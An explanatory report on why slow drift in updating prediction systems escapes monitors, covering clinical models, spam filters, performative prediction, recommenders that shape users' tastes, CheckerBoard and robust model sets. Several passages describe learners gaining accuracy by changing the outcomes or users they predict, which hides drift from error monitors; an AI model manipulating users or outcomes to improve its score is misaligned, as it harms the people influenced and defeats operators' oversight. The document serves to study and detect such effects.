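If a model changes with every new patient, each version makes only one prediction, so no version builds up a record of its own. Jenkins and colleagues propose scoring every prediction against its outcome and judging the updating system as a whole. The combined scores can show a decline across many versions, provided nobody restarts the record whenever the model changes.

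The simplest update, recalibration, corrects a model's outputs without changing its inner workings. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) tested it on a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. They built the model from patients treated between 2007 and 2009, of whom 17.8% died, and applied it to 10,948 patients treated between 2010 and 2015, of whom 13.2% died. One strategy shifted all the predicted risks up or down every three months to match recent outcomes.

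| Strategy | Mismatch between predicted and actual deaths (lower is better) | Ability to rank patients (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 290.5 | 0.603 |
| Shift all the risks every quarter | 29.3 | 0.605 |
| Refit the whole model every quarter | 357.8 | 0.570 |

Shifting the risks removed about nine-tenths of the mismatch but left the ranking almost unchanged, because moving every patient's score by the same amount keeps the patients in the same order. The tiny improvement in the table is possible only because the figures pool patients from different quarters, which received different shifts.

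Ranking patients by risk matters because predicted survival helps decide who receives a donated lung. If a model slowly lost its ability to tell high-risk patients from low-risk ones, recalibration would still keep its average prediction correct. In the extreme case, the model would give every patient the same 13% risk, and 13% of them would die. A monitor that compared predicted with actual death rates would not detect this loss. The lung-transplant data show how much a calibration measure can improve without any improvement in ranking, although they do not show ranking getting worse.

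Refitting the whole model could repair the ranking in principle, but in this study, refitting on only the latest quarter made the model worse. A quarter contained about 456 patients and 60 deaths, too few to estimate 15 parameters reliably. When each refit used the latest eight quarters, the ranking score recovered to 0.602 and the mismatch fell to 25.3. But older data also make the model slower to adjust to drift, so a period long enough for reliable estimates may be too long to track the drift.

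### Prediction ranges that widen after a miss

Some forecasting methods give a range instead of a single number, and adjust the width of the range as they go. Suppose a program forecasts how many messages will arrive tomorrow, and its range should contain the true number on 90% of days. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) introduced adaptive conformal inference, which widens the next range after a miss and narrows it slightly after a hit.

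The method does this by adjusting αₜ, the miss rate it aims for at step t, with a lower αₜ giving a wider range. If α is the long-run target (10% here), γ is the step size, and errₜ is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, the update is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

The paper proves that αₜ always stays between −γ and 1 + γ, so the long-run miss rate approaches the target whatever happens to the data. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) explains that this guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the forecasts, because the updates use only the record of hits and misses. As long as the ranges expand and contract in response, the miss rate returns to the target.

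A CUSUM monitor on those misses may be unable to raise an alarm. Adding up the updates shows that, over any stretch of time, the number of misses beyond the target equals the fall in αₜ divided by γ. Since αₜ can fall by at most 1 + 2γ, the extra misses can never exceed (1 + 2γ)/γ, which is 22 for a step size of γ = 0.05. A CUSUM with the target as its reference and a threshold of 50 would therefore never raise an alarm, even from noise, which would eventually have caused one in the earlier examples.

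The drift shows up instead as wider forecast ranges. If the forecasts get steadily worse, a range that once ran from 9,000 to 11,000 messages might widen to 5,000 to 15,000 while still containing the true number on 90% of days. The wider range reflects the uncertainty accurately but is much less useful for planning. Enforcing the target can also add prediction error, and *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) studies how much.

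### Updates that each pass a check

Many organizations test a new version of a model before replacing the old one. If the test compares the new version only with the one in use, small losses can accumulate. Suppose the spam filter starts at 90% accuracy, and an update passes as long as it loses no more than one percentage point. Ten passing updates can then take the filter to 80%.

The comparison with the latest version is also the hardest to make accurately. If the operator tests two versions on separate samples of 1,000 messages, chance typically shifts the measured difference between them by about 1.3 points, so a one-point loss is hard to detect. A ten-point loss since the first version would be obvious.

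Drug regulators call this problem bio-creep. It can occur when each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last approved one. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied the same risk in medical software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, after the US Food and Drug Administration proposed letting companies update approved algorithms under a protocol agreed in advance. They point out that the risk is greater for software because updates are quick and easy to release.

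One simulation tracked a diagnostic program's sensitivity, the share of sick patients it identifies, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update passed if it was better on one measure and no more than 5 points worse on the other. Each proposed update improved one measure by 1.25 points and worsened the other by 2.5 points, alternating which measure improved. Two updates in a row therefore left both measures 1.25 points lower.

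When a policy compared each proposed update only with the current version, the program was updated about nine times on average. Its specificity fell from 78.7% to 71.9% and its sensitivity from 78.8% to 71.5%. When each proposed update had to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far, the program was updated about once and both measures stayed near 78%.

Comparing proposals only with the original version also prevented most of the decline in that simulation, but it did badly in another, where the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. A fixed standard guards against falling below the starting level, but not against losing later gains. The original program scored 69.7% on both measures. Comparing only with the original gave a final score of 74.9%, while comparing with the latest version or with all the earlier ones gave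 about 80%.

The patient population stayed the same in these simulations, so the updates alone caused the decline. When Feng and colleagues made the relative quality of the models change over time, even comparing each update with every earlier version worked poorly. Bad updates were approved because they looked good at certain moments. Over the whole run, specificity averaged 68.7% with that policy and 71.1% with no updates. Under drift, a comparison made last year may no longer show which version is better today.

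*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) addresses this harder case. It assumes a limit on how fast the population changes, but not on how far it can eventually change. If a model's average loss can rise by up to V in each period, it can rise by up to 50V in 50 periods. The method therefore lets the system abstain from predicting, for a fixed penalty, and guarantees that the average loss will not exceed that penalty by more than a chosen margin. Because this limit on loss is fixed in advance, a long series of small declines in performance can't lower the standard. The guarantee requires correct labels for the monitoring data, which are hard to get for many medical conditions.

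### Drift in what the model should predict

Retraining brings a model closer to its labels, so it can do harm if the labels drift away from what people want. Suppose the spam filter learns from users' reports, and users gradually start to report newsletters they signed up for because reporting is quicker than unsubscribing. The retrained filter learns to block those newsletters for everyone, even for people who want them. Its error rate, measured against the reports, stays at 10%. If wanted newsletters make up 5% of the mail, the error rate measured against what recipients want may have risen by five points.

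Medical labels can shift in a similar way. Feng, Emerson and Simon discuss a blood test for early cancer that treats a doctor's diagnosis within 30 months as the correct answer. Doctors may define the condition differently, and the test result may affect what they do next, so the test can cause drift in its own data. If diagnostic habits change slowly, a test retrained on recent diagnoses will follow those changes whether or not patients benefit.

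A system that acts on its predictions may also lose other properties people depend on, even as its predictions improve. A robot with an updated world model may predict its movements more accurately and still behave unsafely, because engineers tested its emergency stop with the old version. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of such systems, warns that successful adaptation is not evidence that the system is still safe. It finds little direct evidence so far for methods that automatically recertify a world model as it changes.

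In the newsletter example, giving the detector a fixed reference would not help, because the measured error rate never rises. The change would appear only against a second set of labels, such as those people assign to a sample of messages using the original definition of spam.

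## Why is drift caused by the agent itself hard to flag?

Drift caused by the agent itself can be hard to flag because it may reduce the agent's errors. For example, a recommender that slowly shapes its users' tastes may make fewer errors as its influence grows, and an error monitor then records an improvement. A spam filter also helps cause drift, since spammers reword their messages to get past it, but those messages produce errors that a detector can count.

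Self-induced drift, also called performative drift, is change that a system's own predictions or actions cause in its environment. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026), a review of 84 works, describes two directions it can take. In a self-fulfilling loop, acting on a prediction makes the predicted outcome more likely, as when doctors withdraw treatment from a patient predicted to die. In a self-negating or self-defeating loop, acting on the prediction makes the outcome less likely, as when a hospital gives extra care to patients with a high predicted risk of readmission.

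### Models that help create their own data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is supposed to predict. Its example is a bank that expects an applicant to default, charges a high interest rate, and so makes default more likely.

In ordinary machine learning, the data come from a fixed distribution D. In performative prediction, they come from D(θ), where θ stands for the parameters of the model in use, so each model has its own distribution. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that appear once people act on its predictions:

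PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

The usual response to drift is to retrain. Here, that means deploying a model, collecting the resulting data, fitting the best model to those data and deploying the new model. A model is performatively stable if this process returns the same model. It is then the best model for the data it helped create, but another model might do better on the data that would result if it were deployed instead. The performatively optimal model is the one with the lowest performative risk.

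Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time before anyone publishes a forecast, and each percentage point the forecast is above 50% adds 0.2 points to the chance of heads.

| Forecast of heads | Actual chance of heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, unpublished | 70% | 0.210 |
| 70%, published | 74% | 0.194 |
| 74%, after one retraining | 74.8% | 0.189 |
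| 75%, stable | 75% | 0.188 |
| 83.3%, optimal | 76.7% | 0.183 |

The error falls at every step, so a detector that looks for rising error won't flag the drift. The stable forecast matches the probability of the coin it produces. The optimal forecast is nearly seven points too high but has a lower squared error, because the exaggeration makes the coin more predictable. A system rewarded only for accuracy can therefore gain by changing the outcome it predicts.

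If publishing the forecast instead lowered the chance of heads by the same amount, the error would jump from 0.210 to 0.226 and settle at about 0.222 after retraining. An error monitor could in principle detect this self-defeating loop, but it could not distinguish it from a change with an outside cause.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (curved enough to have one clear minimum) and small changes in the model don't change the data too much. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves more broadly that any algorithm that learns continuously converges to performative stability, regardless of how the data respond to it, if its average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. Miller,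 Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) note in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can still be far from optimal, even by the standard of performative risk.

### A recommender that gets more accurate by changing its user

Suppose a recommender keeps showing a user the same kind of video. The user's chance of clicking starts at 0.5, and each showing closes 10⁻⁴ of the remaining gap to 1. After t showings, the chance is 1 − 0.5 × (1 − 10⁻⁴)ᵗ. The table gives the error rate of a recommender that always predicts a click. The last column shows how far an updating predictor's estimate trails the true chance when its memory length is τ = 100.

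| Showings | Chance of a click | Error rate | Lag of the updating predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.55 | 45% | 0.0045 |
| 5,000 | 0.70 | 30% | 0.0030 |
| 10,000 | 0.82 | 18% | 0.0018 |
| 20,000 | 0.93 | 7% | 0.0007 |
| 50,000 | 0.997 | 0.3% | 0.00003 |

DDM would keep lowering its stored minimum as the errors fell, and would never raise an alarm on the average path. A CUSUM that also detected falls, with a fixed reference of 50% and the earlier settings, would raise one after about 1,600 showings. But the operator would learn only that the recommender had become more accurate, and the same alarm would occur if it had learned what the user already liked.

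The updating predictor hides even more of the drift. The chance of a click changes by at most 0.00005 per showing, so the predictor's lag of vτ is at most 0.005. That bound equals CUSUM's tolerance, so a CUSUM on the forecast errors doesn't climb on the average path.

A better test would not help much, because the forecast errors contain at most about 0.35 units of evidence that the forecasts are biased, however long the monitoring lasts. With a 3% false-alarm probability, even the best test of those errors has only about a 15% chance of ever detecting the bias. A plot of the click rate would show the rise from 50% to 93%, but not its cause.

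The change may not be harmful. The click record would look the same whether the user had discovered a lasting interest or been worn down by seeing little else.

### Earlier work on recommenders that change their users

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* to describe an algorithm's effect on the distribution of its own inputs. They were concerned that a learner might improve its score by causing the shift. In their toy model of content recommendation, this happened when they added meta-learning, an outer process that adjusts how the system learns. As a remedy, they moved learners between environments so that a learner would not benefit from the changes it had caused.

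Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to predict such changes before deployment. They used records of past interactions to model how users' preferences evolve, then estimated the changes that a new recommender would cause. They could then penalize changes outside a range they considered safe. Their experiments used simulated users, so they could check the estimates against the users' true preferences. With real users, the estimates would depend on how well a new recommender's effects could be predicted from the old records.

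The recommender in the table can change its users just by continuing to show them the same kind of video, even if it has no incentive to change them. More recent work has therefore also tried to detect the influence directly, whether or not the system gains from it.

### At a stable point, the drift is over

An auditor who started monitoring the recommender after 50,000 showings would find a steady stream with almost no errors. No detector could find drift in that stream, because hardly any drift is left. Retraining would produce nearly the same model, and a click rate of 99.7% would look normal against any reference taken from recent data.

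Even before that point, a monitor has limited time to detect the drift, because half of the total change happens in the first 6,900 showings. A monitor that starts after 20,000 showings has less than seven percentage points of change left to detect.

Switching off the recommender would reveal its influence only if the user's tastes then changed back. Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same distribution of data, which implies that going back to the old system would also bring back the old data. But a user may keep the new interest after the recommender stops promoting it, and then a test that begins at the stable point will find no difference between the recommender being on and off.

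### Nobody observes what would have happened otherwise

To show that the recommender caused the change, the operator needs to know how often the user would have clicked without it. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) points out that this makes monitoring a causal problem, which limits what ordinary records can show. A spam filter that deletes blocked mail has a similar gap in its records, because recipients can report spam that gets through but not a wanted message they never saw.

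Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) give a hypothetical example in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*. A model trained on patients from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so this group stops receiving it. More of them die, and the retrained model puts their chance of survival at 0%. If better ECMO machines could now save some of these patients, the hospital's data would not show it, because nobody in the group receives the treatment.

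Some measures of accuracy can even improve while patients do worse. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a cancer center that limits radiotherapy to patients with the longest predicted survival. Those patients have slow-growing tumors, but fast-growing tumors respond better to the treatment. The numbers below are illustrative and assume that half the patients have each tumor type.

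| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumors treated |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survival, slow-growing tumors | 60% | 60% |
| Six-month survival, fast-growing tumors | 40% | 20% |
| Overall survival | 50% | 40% |
| Model's ranking score (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The model ranks patients better after deployment because the policy has widened the gap between the two groups. A monitor that tracked only the ranking score would report an improvement.

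A calibration check would catch this at first, because the model predicts 40% survival for patients of whom only 20% survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their simplified setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment made no difference to outcomes. A loss of calibration can therefore be a clue that a model is influencing outcomes. Retraining removes that clue, because once the model predicts 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumors, its forecasts match the results of its own policy.

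### Successful treatment can look like a failing model

Doctors usually act on a warning to prevent what it predicts. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If doctors respond with fluids and drugs and the patient's blood pressure never falls that low, the model appears to have overestimated the risk. Researchers call such models "victims of their own success" because they look less accurate when treatment is more effective.

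Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, compared actual readmissions at Vanderbilt University Medical Center from January 2018 to March 2022 with the number a model predicted. The ratio of actual to predicted readmissions showed no significant trend for the first two and a half years, but may have fallen in the last year. A fall could mean that care had improved or that the model had become less accurate. The hospital used this model to measure the quality of its care, so the two explanations would call for opposite responses. The records also missed some patients who were readmitted elsewhere.

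The effects of treatment and drift can also cancel out. Suppose a model correctly gives a group of patients a 20% risk of septic shock, and its warnings lead to treatment that prevents a quarter of the cases. The observed rate falls to 15%. If the patients then gradually become sicker, and their risk without treatment climbs to 27%, the observed rate returns to about 20%. The predicted and observed rates match again, even though the model now greatly underestimates the risk for untreated patients. If the hospital stopped the extra treatment because the rates matched, the observed rate would jump to 27%.

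Retraining on such data can make matters worse. The records now contain patients who had serious warning signs but survived because of treatment, so a new model may learn that the signs are less dangerous than they are. Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated this using 130,000 intensive-care admissions from hospitals in New York and Boston, according to Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the results for three scenarios:

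- A model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining.
- A new model for predicting deaths lost 8% to 15% of its specificity when doctors had already been using a model that predicted kidney injury.
- When doctors used both models at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

The second scenario is especially hard to monitor, because the team running one model may not know how another model has changed its data. The admissions were real, but the researchers simulated the models' effects on care, so the figures don't show how large the losses are in practice.

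### Monitoring only the untreated patients

One workaround is to exclude patients whose outcomes treatment may have changed. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) developed a version of CUSUM for patients who receive only standard care. These patients tend to have a lower predicted risk, so their overall error rate is misleading. The method instead checks whether patients with the same predicted risk have the same outcomes as before.

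This works if doctors' treatment decisions depend only on the prediction and other recorded information. It can also work if doctors use unrecorded information, as long as the resulting bias stays constant. A doctor who starts to distrust the model and relies more on a patient's appearance could change that bias. In simulations, this kind of change made CUSUM slower to detect the model's decline.

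Doctors who trust the model too much can also delay detection. Feng and colleagues simulated doctors who treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. Detection took much longer when the drift mainly affected high-risk patients, because few of them remained untreated. When the drift affected low-risk and high-risk patients equally, the doctors' trust made little difference.

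These simulations used abrupt changes, so they provide little direct evidence about slow drift. Slow drift would also give doctors more time to change how they use the model, which makes a constant bias less plausible.

### CheckerBoard: changing the predictions on purpose

If the drift responds to predictions, deliberately changing the predictions should change the drift. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues used this idea in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* to build a detector called CheckerBoard. In a task with two classes, it works as follows:

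1. It divides the range of one input into regions and gives every example in a region the same predicted class, regardless of the right answer.
2. After a set number of examples, called a trial, it swaps the classes assigned to the regions. The default trial length is 1,000.
3. For each trial, it compares the first 100 examples with the last 100 and measures how much more or less common the correctly and incorrectly predicted examples became.
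4. After 100,000 examples, it tests statistically whether those changes differ between correct and incorrect predictions.

In a self-fulfilling loop, examples that receive a particular prediction become more common, and the pattern reverses when CheckerBoard swaps the classes. Drift from outside causes is unlikely to reverse at the same moments, but it can still distort the test result if, for example, a cluster of data happens to move from one region to another during a trial.

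The experiments used artificial data sources. A source's weight determined how often it produced examples, and feedback strength was how much the weight changed after a prediction that triggered the loop. The detection rates below come from sets of 50 runs.

| Feedback strength | Self-defeating loops | Self-fulfilling loop in one class only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 10% | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 4% | 10% |
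| 0.001 | 50% | 72% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 96% |

At the weakest feedback strength, CheckerBoard did no better than with no feedback. A source in these runs started with an average weight of about 0.5 and received roughly 50 predictions per trial, so the weakest feedback changed its weight by only about 1% before the classes swapped and the effect began to reverse. Longer trials improved detection of weak feedback, but they also leave more time for outside drift to interfere.

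Across all the experiments, CheckerBoard falsely detected feedback in up to 20% of runs, more than the test's 1% significance level suggests.

The same study tested DDM and ADWIN with two simple classifiers. DDM failed in every scenario because it detects drift from rising errors, and the self-fulfilling loops could make the classifier more accurate. ADWIN, which the study describes as a feature-based detector, outperformed CheckerBoard and reliably detected all but the weakest drift when the classifier always predicted one class for positive inputs and the other for negative inputs. Neither DDM nor ADWIN worked reliably when the classifier guessed at random, because random guesses didn't push the data in a consistent direction.

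ADWIN is therefore a reasonable choice for noticing that inputs are changing, but it can't tell whether the system caused the change. CheckerBoard can offer evidence about the cause, at the price of many wrong predictions. When it shared the stream with the positive-or-negative classifier, it needed most of the examples for itself:

| Share of examples given to CheckerBoard | Detection rate, two regions | Detection rate, four regions |
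|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 75% | 58% | 100% |
| 50% | 4% | 12% |

The classifier quickly pushed the data towards a stable point, after which little drift remained to be found. Using four regions slowed this down, because some examples on each side of zero always received the "wrong" class.

If CheckerBoard were wrong half the time, letting it classify three quarters of the mail would raise a spam filter's error rate from 10% to about 40%, which no email provider would accept for long. CheckerBoard also failed on credit card data in which only 0.172% of transactions were fraudulent. The study found no real datasets with known performative drift, so it had to add artificial feedback to all the real datasets it used.

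### Randomizing predictions before deployment

A follow-up study, *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026), tests before anyone deploys a model whether its predictions would influence outcomes. It assigns each case one of two predictions at random, lets people act on it, and compares the outcomes of the two groups. Random assignment matters because a good model gives different predictions to different kinds of people, whose outcomes would differ anyway.

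If the outcome occurs with probability a in one group and b in the other, their formula for the number of cases needed in each group is

N = 3.841 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

Here 3.841 is the cut-off for a chi-squared test at the 5% level. Detecting a difference between 50% and 60% takes about 190 cases per group, and between 10% and 11% about 7,200. These estimates are low because the formula finds the sample size at which the expected result only just reaches the cut-off, so the test would detect the difference about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it takes about twice as many cases.

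Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for combinations of effect size and sample size where the effect is too weak to detect. They found an example in data from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion site that had randomly varied where recommended items appeared on the page. Position had a statistically significant effect on clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The effect was tiny, and even with samples of 100,000 from the men's data, it was detectable only 52% of the time.

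The test compares average outcomes, so it can miss influence that pushes some people one way and others the opposite way. It is also poorly suited to slow drift because it measures the effect of one prediction on one outcome. In the recommender example, a single showing raises the chance of a click from 0.5 to 0.50005. By the formula, detecting that increase would take about 770 million users in each group.

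### Holdout groups and their limits

A holdout group makes slow influence easier to detect by letting it accumulate. The operator withholds the recommender's choices from a randomly chosen group of users and later compares them with everyone else. After 500 showings, the click rates in the example differ by 2.4 percentage points, and the formula gives a required sample of about 3,200 users in each group. After 2,000 showings, they differ by 9 points, and about 230 users in each group are enough. Waiting allows a smaller test, but the recommender keeps changing its users in the meantime.

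The holdout should begin before the system has had much effect. If it begins at the stable point and users keep their new tastes, both groups will have the same click rate. An operator who may need the comparison later therefore has to set it up before there is any sign of a problem.

The agent's influence can also reach the holdout group. Video makers may start producing whatever the recommender promotes, and held-out users choose from the same altered selection. If held-out users experience half of the effect, the difference between the groups halves and the test needs about four times as many users. If they experience all of it, the groups don't differ and the test can't detect the effect, even though everyone has changed. Spam filters have the same problem when spammers reword their messages to beat the filter and send them to everyone, including people without it.

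Randomizing whole hospitals or regions reduces spillover. van Amsterdam and colleagues consider this design, called a cluster-randomized trial, the best way to show that a prediction model is safe to use. But patients in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes, so each one adds less information. With 100 patients in each of ten hospitals and a modest correlation of 0.05 between outcomes in the same hospital, 1,000 patients provide about as much information as 170 independent ones.

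Balcarcel and colleagues add that such trials can be expensive, hard to organize or unethical. They can also take years, and by then the patients, the treatments and the model may all have changed. A trial can show whether introducing a model helped, but it can't detect drift once the comparison group is gone.

Withholding a model from a random half of hospitals is easier to defend ethically while the model is unproven and might do harm than once there is good evidence that it saves lives. Feng and colleagues cite a sepsis warning system that reduced deaths in hospital, and a permanent holdout would deny its warnings to some patients. They suggest randomly withholding a model's recommendations only where that is ethical.

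Gower-Winter and Krempl say it may be inappropriate to deploy a machine-learning model at all if its influence may be subtle, random predictions would be too costly or unethical, and no other method can detect the influence. That would rule out some useful systems whose influence is harmless. But small effects can add up, as in the recommender example, where a change of 0.005 percentage points per showing eventually moved the user's click rate from 50% to 93%.

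## What happens when an agent checks its observations against a set of models?

If an agent allows for many possible models of its environment, it can't detect slow drift while the environment still matches one of them. Once the environment has drifted just outside the set, the agent can lose a lot before it detects the change, because such a small departure takes a long time to confirm.

Suppose a delivery robot can take either the main road or a shortcut through a market. The main road always takes 15 minutes, while the shortcut takes 10 when clear and 20 when blocked. The robot doesn't know p, the chance that the shortcut is clear. From its records, the robot estimates that p is about 0.55, and its designers allow for anything from 0.5 to 0.6. That range is its model set, the models it treats as possible.

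The robot chooses the route with the best worst-case average time. At p = 0.5, the shortcut averages 15 minutes, the same as the main road, and the robot takes the shortcut in a tie. It also counts clear and blocked trips. If the counts are inconsistent with every value of p from 0.5 to 0.6, the robot falls back to using only the main road and calling an operator.

### While the truth stays inside the set

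If p falls from 0.55 to 0.5, the average shortcut trip lengthens from 14.5 minutes to 15. The tally stays consistent with the set, because p never leaves it. Deliveries have become slower, but the robot only guaranteed an average of 15 minutes, so the guarantee holds.

Whether a guarantee holds under drift in general depends on the assumptions about change behind it. In a robust Markov decision process, the agent moves between states by choosing actions, and an imagined opponent picks the worst transition probabilities that the set of models allows. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) quotes Iyengar's 2005 distinction between a static opponent, which must keep one choice of probabilities, and a dynamic opponent, which may choose again every time the agent acts. A guarantee against the dynamic opponent covers any drift inside the set.

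An opponent that can switch models often leads to the same guarantee as one that cannot. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves this for an agent whose choices depend only on its current state, provided the set of models is "rectangular", meaning that the probabilities for one state can vary independently of those for any other. The worst probabilities for the agent in a given state are then the same on every visit, so the opponent gains nothing by switching.

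The guarantee can fail if the set links the transition probabilities of different states. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, there are two states, and an agent earns a point whenever it stays where it is. In each model in the set, the agent goes to state A next with the same probability λ from either state. If λ is fixed, the agent stays put at least half the time in the long run. If λ alternates between 0 and 1, the agent can move at every step and earn nothing. Slow drift is much less dangerous here, because λ hardly changes over the steps that matter to any one decision.

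An agent that relies on what it has learned can also lose a guarantee when its environment changes. Suppose a reward lies behind one of two doors. If the reward never moves, an agent that tries one door knows the right choice from then on. If it can move between visits, no strategy guarantees more than half the rewards, as Grand-Clément shows for a similar problem. Likewise, if the better door slowly becomes the worse one, an agent that has stopped comparing the doors may keep choosing the one that used to be better.

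### Just outside the set

Once p falls below 0.5, the robot's guarantee no longer holds. If p is 0.5 − d, each shortcut trip takes 10d minutes longer on average than the main road. Only evidence against the closest model in the set counts, and each trip provides about 2d² of it, since the noise σ is 0.5 near p = 0.5. Halving d therefore halves the average loss per trip but cuts the evidence per trip to a quarter.

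Suppose the robot accepts a probability of a = 0.001 of wrongly rejecting the whole set, so it waits for 6.9 units of evidence. At p = 0.45, a gap of 0.05, it needs about 1,400 trips and loses half a minute on each, for a total of 12 hours. At p = 0.49, a gap of 0.01, it loses six seconds per trip but needs about 35,000 trips, for a total of 58 hours. If the drift stopped at p = 0.499, the robot could lose 580 hours over 3.5 million trips.

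The next table follows a steady slide that starts at p = 0.55. Like the earlier evidence figures, these are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Drift speed v | Trips inside the set | Further trips until a contradiction | p by then | Time lost outside the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 5,000 | 4,700 | 0.453 | 18 hours |
| 10⁻⁶ | 50,000 | 22,000 | 0.478 | 40 hours |
| 10⁻⁷ | 500,000 | 101,000 | 0.490 | 85 hours |

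The losses are this large because the two routes tie at the edge of the set. If the main road took 17 minutes, the shortcut would remain the better route until p fell below 0.3. The robot's trips would take longer than guaranteed, but it would lose nothing by taking the shortcut.

In longer tasks, one wrong probability can affect many later steps. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the simulation lemma, a standard result that limits how far a plan's real value can differ from its value in the model. The limit grows in proportion to the error in the transition probabilities and with the square of the planning horizon. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) derives a tighter limit that grows less than proportionally with the error. An agent that plans far ahead may therefore lose much more value from a small gap between its model and the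 environment, even though each visit gives it no more evidence of that gap.

### When the check fires

If p fell suddenly to 0.3, the robot's observations would contradict its set of models within about 85 trips. As the table shows, slow drift triggers the check while p is still well above 0.3, but only after many more trips.

The counts are of visits to the affected state and action. If only one trip in a hundred passes the market, 35,000 visits take 3.5 million trips. A robot that always takes the main road gets no evidence about the shortcut, so a cautious agent can be slowest to learn about the options it avoids.

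If the robot checks only the overall share of clear trips, a long history makes it slower to find a contradiction, just as it makes DDM slower to raise an alarm. The robot can avoid this delay by testing recent stretches separately.

Randomness in the environment makes the check slow. *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (2025) points out that if both the environment and the agent's behaviour are deterministic, a single visit to a new state is a sign of change. Likewise, if every model in the robot's set predicted that the shortcut would always be clear, one blocked trip would contradict them all.

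An alarm is useful only if the fallback still works. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) describes a controller that, under normal conditions, takes only actions that keep a fallback available. From any point, the fallback must be able to reach a safe "recovery set" of states within a fixed number of steps. But if a planner uses the model set to verify its fallback, undetected drift outside the set also makes that verification less reliable.

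### Refitting the set

The robot's designers could keep refitting the set to the robot's latest 10,000 shortcut trips. An average over that many trips typically varies by 0.005 by chance, so a range extending 3.3 times that amount on either side would be about ±0.0165. At v = 10⁻⁶, the average trails the true p by 0.005, so the true p stays inside the moving set and the check isn't expected to fire. To stay outside the set, p would have to drift faster than about 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ per trip.

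Refitting also prevents most of the loss. As p falls towards 0.5, the worst case for the shortcut becomes longer than 15 minutes, so the robot correctly switches to the main road without needing a contradiction.

But if both routes slowly get worse together, switching doesn't help. The observations keep matching the models because the models are refitted, as happens with any moving reference. The operator therefore gets no alert, even when deliveries take far longer than originally guaranteed.

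### Widening the set

Designers who expect drift can instead make the set of models larger. In *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lecarpentier and Rachelson (2019) assume a known limit on how fast the environment can change. Their planner starts from a correct model of the present and allows for a wider range of models the further ahead it looks. It chooses the action with the best worst-case outcome over that range.

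The same idea applies to the time since the robot's last reliable estimate. If p can change by at most 10⁻⁶ per trip and the estimate is 50,000 trips old, the designers would extend the set by 0.05 at each end, so that it runs from 0.45 to 0.65. Drift within that limit can then never move p outside the set, so it never triggers the check.

This approach makes the robot more cautious. At p = 0.45 the shortcut would average 15.5 minutes, so the robot takes the main road. If p is still 0.55, this wastes half a minute per trip, or about 420 hours over 50,000 trips, compared with the 40 hours lost by waiting for a contradiction in the table's middle row. The robot also stops collecting the observations that could show its caution is unnecessary.

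A smaller set has the opposite effect. In *Fallback-Safe MPC*, shrinking the set that describes normal perception errors makes the controller quicker to trigger its fallback.

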